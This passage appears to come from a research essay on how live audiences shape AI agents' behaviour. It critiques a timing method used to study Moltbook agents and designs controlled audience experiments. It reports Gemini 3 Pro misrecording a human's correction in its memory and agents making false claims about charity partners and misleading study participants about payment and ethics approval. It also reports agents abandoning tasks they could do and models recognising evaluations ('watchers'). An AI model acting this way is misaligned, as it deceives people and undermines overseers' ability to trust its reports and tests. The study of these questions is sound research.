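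Looking only at an agent's next action also misses slow effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro uploaded its bear shirt about two weeks after the trolls posted. To detect an influence like that, a researcher would at least have to continue each branch until the agent next wrote to its memory, then check whether the notes included the viewer's claim.

### Posting rhythms and an outage on Moltbook

When nobody can rerun an agent, timing might still provide evidence of who was behind its behavior. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had seemed to claim consciousness, found a religion called Crustafarianism and declare hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used timing to investigate whether people had prompted them to.

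Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a schedule. According to Li, the schedule for Moltbook was every four hours or longer. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, and less regularly when a person tells it to post. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. Of 55,932 agents, 9,838 had posted the five or more times needed to classify them. About 15.3% of these counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

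The method has a serious weakness, because agents also decide whether to post each time they wake. If an agent posts with probability $p$ at each check, the gaps between its posts have

$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}.$$

An agent that posts at half its checks scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, even if no person intervenes. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous.

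Interruptions distort the score even more. Moltbook went offline for about two days after a security breach. If an agent posted 20 times, exactly four hours apart except for one 44-hour gap during the outage, its CoV would be about 1.5, and Li's method would classify it as human-influenced. Li doesn't mention removing the outage from the calculation.

The outage is also Li's main test of the method. The restart canceled every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each one. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But the outage left a long gap in the records of agents that had also posted before it, which could have made their timing look irregular. Elsewhere, Li writes that the scheduled agents resumed before human operators did, and treats this as support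 for the method too. Since Li counts both orders as support, the outage provides little evidence that the method works.

Several other figures don't fit together:

- Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the times given for its start and end are almost 68 hours apart. Another passage has the site going down a day later, which would give 44.
- The share of irregular agents is 36.9% in the outage test and 54.8% in the main results.
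- Li reports that a language model analyzed the content of every post, and also that this analysis was unavailable for the full dataset.
- The agents classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, though waking every four hours allows only six checks. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), which also uses irregular gaps as a sign of human posting, gives OpenClaw's default as every 30 minutes.

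The study also reports that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, based on 405,707 comments up to February 5. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, counted 814,983 comments on February 5 alone, so the four accounts' true share was probably much smaller. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

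Li cites better evidence that people were heavily involved, including security researchers' finding that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents and a report that anyone could post as any agent through its exposed database. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an early analysis, had described the site as one where only verified agents could post and humans could only observe. That assumption was clearly unsafe, but the figures of 15.3% and 54.8% still shouldn't be treated as measurements of who was in control.

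Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that nobody can tell from a single public post whether a person directed it, because a hidden instruction could have produced the same text at the same time. The only exception they allow is when an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, which makes it more likely that the agent acted on its own. A slow response is consistent with either explanation. They also found that agents with better-verified accounts posted less regularly, and took this as a sign of spontaneity, whereas Li would take it as a sign of human involvement.

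The timing of posts can at best reveal a person who interrupts the agent's schedule. Dube and colleagues inspected OpenClaw and concluded that what an agent writes depends mostly on its identity file, its instructions and the contents of its context window. Someone who writes "you are the prophet of a crab religion" into the identity file shapes every post without changing when the agent posts.

An outage on a stream could isolate the audience's effect better than the one on Moltbook, where the agents stopped as well. If a stream's chat failed for an hour while the agent kept running, the messages would disappear and little else would change.

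### Three kinds of audience

A planned experiment can go further than old logs. Each run would start with the same model, harness, memory and goal, and chance would decide which of three conditions it gets:

- **No audience.** The agent receives no messages.
- **Recorded replay.** The agent receives messages saved from another run, at the times when viewers originally sent them.
- **Reactive audience.** Viewers watch this agent and write to it.

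Suppose the outcome is derailment, meaning that the agent has abandoned its goal by the end of the run, and write $D$ for the share of runs in which this happens. Then

$$\text{effect of the messages} = D_{\text{replay}} - D_{\text{none}}$$

$$\text{effect of the loop} = D_{\text{reactive}} - D_{\text{replay}}$$

Suppose agents derail in 20% of runs with no audience, 35% with replayed messages and 50% with a reactive audience. The messages add 15 points, and the feedback between agent and audience adds another 15. With helpful viewers, both the messages and the feedback could lower the rate instead.

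The replay condition works because it keeps the number, wording and timing of the messages but stops the agent's behavior from affecting them. Psychologists call this a yoked control. Each replay run should use the messages from a different reactive run, so that both conditions contain the same messages overall. The operator must also keep the harness unchanged during each run, since mid-run edits caused much of the uncertainty about Gemini's first Pokémon run.

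Even perfect replays don't fully separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the loop, because the recorded viewers were already reacting to an agent. If trolls noticed that the agent was gullible and wrote more, the recording includes their extra messages, and the comparison counts them as part of the messages' effect. The loop's share therefore includes only what viewers add by responding to this particular agent.

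### When replayed messages stop fitting

The larger problem is that replayed messages stop matching what the agent is doing. A viewer in the recording may tell the agent to shorten a store name when the agent in the new run has already opened its store. Such messages could confuse the agent or teach it to ignore the chat, which doesn't happen with live viewers. If the viewers are helpful, the mismatch makes their messages look less useful than they were and exaggerates the benefit of the loop. If they are trolls, the error could go in either direction, because irrelevant messages might distract the agent more or be easier to dismiss.

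Recorded messages can stop fitting what the agent is doing as a replay goes on, so it helps to keep replays short. The researcher saves the agent's state, records a reactive audience from that point, and starts each replay from the same state, so the messages fit at the start. If each step the agent takes has a 10% chance of making the rest of the recording irrelevant, the recording still fits in about 59% of replays after five steps ($0.9^5$) and about 12% after 20.

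Researchers should also measure how well the audience's messages fit the run. People who don't know which condition they are reading could judge whether each message makes sense at that point. Averaging these judgments over all branches could hide poor fit, as one of Mahale's analyses suggests. He held an agent's later actions at their original values, much as a replay holds the audience's messages, and measured how plausible those actions still were. The average was one-half whatever the settings, but in his main example the old actions fitted about 90% of the time when the earlier step hadn't changed and 10% when it had. Researchers should therefore report fit separately for branches where the agent departed from the original run, because that is where a replay and a live audience differ.

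A fourth condition could help estimate the mismatch's effect. Some agents would receive messages recorded at an unrelated moment, which hardly ever fit. If these messages derail the agent as often as ordinary replays do, their content probably matters less than the interruptions.

Short branches can show whether more viewers join in after an agent falls for a joke, but not whether the agent loses its followers over the next month.

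### How many runs would it take?

A standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each condition to detect a difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For the illustrative rise from 20% to 50%, $n$ is about 39 runs per condition, or 117 for all three.

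That is enough to compare a reactive audience with none. Measuring how much of the 30 points comes from the messages and how much from the loop takes many more runs, because each part is smaller than the total.

| Comparison (illustrative rates) | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| None and reactive, 20% and 50% | 39 |
| None and replay, 20% and 35% | 138 |
| Replay and reactive, 35% and 50% | 170 |

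A field project usually has a single run. Suppose an agent with viewers derails in that run. This result is 2.5 times as likely if such agents derail 50% of the time as if they derail 20% of the time. Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should now be only about 71% confident in the higher one. Tekofsky therefore calls the AI Village an existence proof rather than a controlled experiment. The Village has one copy of each model with one set of memories, and she asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would also have come to expect system bugs everywhere, or whether a few early misclicks led the Village's copy to expect them.

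Full-length repeats are infeasible. The Village's first fundraiser ran for at least 60 hours, so running 117 repeats of that length one after another, at the original two hours per weekday, would take more than 13 years. The same number of two-hour branches would take 234 hours in total, and many could run at once.

But 39 branches from one saved moment show only what tends to happen at that moment. An agent that has just failed at something may be much easier to distract than one that is making progress. A better design would take a few branches from each of several dozen moments, chosen before anyone sees the outcomes, and count each moment, rather than each branch, as one observation.

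The reactive condition is also the hardest to run, since every run needs its own audience. Viewers who return for another run will already know which jokes worked. Language models could play the viewers, as in *LiveSim*, but then the experiment would measure a feedback loop between models.

### What an episode without an audience leaves out

Short episodes can restore some of what disappears with the audience.

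| What is missing | Can a short episode restore it? |
|---|---|
| Rescue from dead ends | Mostly, if helpers can see the screen and write to the agent |
| Distraction and hostile input | Partly. Scripts can test obedience, but a campaign needs people who adapt |
| Donors and customers | Partly, if viewers have real money that they could keep |
| Reputation built over weeks | Hardly at all |
| Pressure on the operator | Only if the operator takes part in the experiment |
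| Outside observers | Partly, if researchers publish the full recordings |

Rescuing an agent can involve more than giving it a hint. After the Village's chat closed, agents could still use a form to ask people for help with things they couldn't do themselves. Kozobarich and Horwitz's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes how Binksmith told the agents that their supposed software bugs were mostly their own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro didn't accept this and asked for a volunteer to reproduce the bugs. When the attempt failed, it wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself, and didn't mention Binksmith. If the agents had had nobody to ask, neither the correction nor Gemini's altered account of it would have happened.

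To study donations, an experimenter could give each viewer five dollars to keep or donate. Donating would then mean giving up money, but the experiment wouldn't reproduce the way strangers found the Village's agents and grew fond of them.

Reputation is the hardest thing to restore once the audience is removed. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a page that tracks one of the 2026 agents, lists 1,166 hours of activity and 197,111 computer actions for that agent. Its goal at the time was to gain as many followers as possible on delve.town. A two-hour episode would cover less than 0.2% of those hours. Researchers could load the agent's saved memory into an experiment, but the participants wouldn't remember the agent.

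An experiment could also test the audience's effect on operators. A researcher might recruit several operators to run the same Pokémon agent, show the viewers' chat to a random half of them, and record every edit they make. If the operators who saw the chat intervened more often, that would be direct evidence that viewers influence operators, which is hard to establish for Hershey and Zhang. The runs should last a few weeks, because a two-hour episode would be too short for viewers to wear an operator down.

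Long-term observers notice slow changes that a researcher who reads only two-hour transcripts would miss. Kozobarich and Horwitz, who have no connection to AI Digest and have watched for many hours, saw the Claude agents gradually adopt the Geminis' belief that the environment was broken and stop attempting tasks they could have done. At one point, the agents convinced themselves that the staff hadn't spoken to them for two months. The observers say their account isn't rigorous, and they may remember the dramatic cases best.

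### Does the agent think it is being watched?

Removing viewers may also change what an agent assumes about its situation. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 the Village's agents more often assumed they were in training or being tested. On December 31, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the date in its reasoning and added "in this simulation", although it was working on the real internet with people watching.

This reflects Gemini 3 Pro more than the Village. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model often thinks it is being evaluated when it isn't, including when someone only wants help with writing. Kozobarich and Horwitz suggest that the problem is worse because the model is reluctant to believe that time has passed since its training data ended. They also suspect that a separate model writes the summaries of Gemini's reasoning that viewers see, in which case some of the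 odd remarks may not be Gemini's own.

Other models produce similar reasoning, and training can make it more common. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined part of o3's training. On tests of whether the model behaved as intended, the share of responses that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though OpenAI hadn't trained the model on those tests. The model also began to use words such as "watchers" for whoever might be grading it. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

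It's less clear how much these beliefs change behavior. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3's remarks about being tested affected how often it misbehaved. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites newer research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. The results may differ because the models were different. A model may also recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it examined distinguished internally between evaluation and real use, at least in some of its layers. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

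Short branches from real logs should raise less suspicion of a test than invented scenarios do. Williams and colleagues found that models replying to replayed ChatGPT conversations suspected a test about as often as models in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. OpenAI adds that models don't seem able to tell such replays from real traffic. An agent may spot a replay more easily if the websites in it are imitations.

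None of these studies tests the effect of believing that a crowd is watching, which is different from believing that someone is grading the answers. An agent that thinks it has a thousand viewers might avoid embarrassing mistakes or play to the crowd even if it receives no messages. The three-condition experiment could test this by telling half the agents in the no-audience condition that people are watching silently. If those agents behave differently from the other half, some of the apparent effect of messages comes from knowing that there are viewers.

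### The case for leaving the audience out

For many purposes, an audience makes an agent's behavior harder to interpret. If viewers solve an agent's picture puzzles and point out its errors, its successes exaggerate what it can do alone. The AI Village's agents sent their false claims about charity partners after the chat had closed, so no viewer had talked them into it. Kozobarich and Horwitz also value the closed chat because they think it shows what the models are like when nobody is prompting them.

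Removing one influence at a time has already been useful in the Village. In the original gaming competition, agents announced which games they were doing well at, and others copied them. When AI Digest repeated the competition without letting agents share information, each stayed with the first game it picked. Tekofsky also reports that single agents given a Village goal were typically about as effective as the whole group. These tests removed the influence of other agents, but the same method would work for viewers, and it takes far fewer resources than recruiting a crowd.

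Another laboratory could never exactly repeat an experiment with a live crowd, because the crowd can't be reset. Its members sleep, learn, talk to each other elsewhere and read about the experiment. An episode without viewers is better for measuring what a model can do, but it is misleading when used to predict how an agent will behave in public, where people will try to help it, trick it and give it money.

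Live experiments also raise problems of consent. People who join a stream's chat haven't agreed to take part in research, and some may be children. Researchers would have to tell them about the study, which might change how they behave. An agent can add to the problem. When the Village's agents ran their own study, AI Digest had to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. Replaying recorded messages avoids some of these problems, because nobody new is exposed to the agent. But the viewers who joked about squirrels in 2025 never agreed to have their messages replayed to other models, and a distinctive joke can identify its author even with the name removed.
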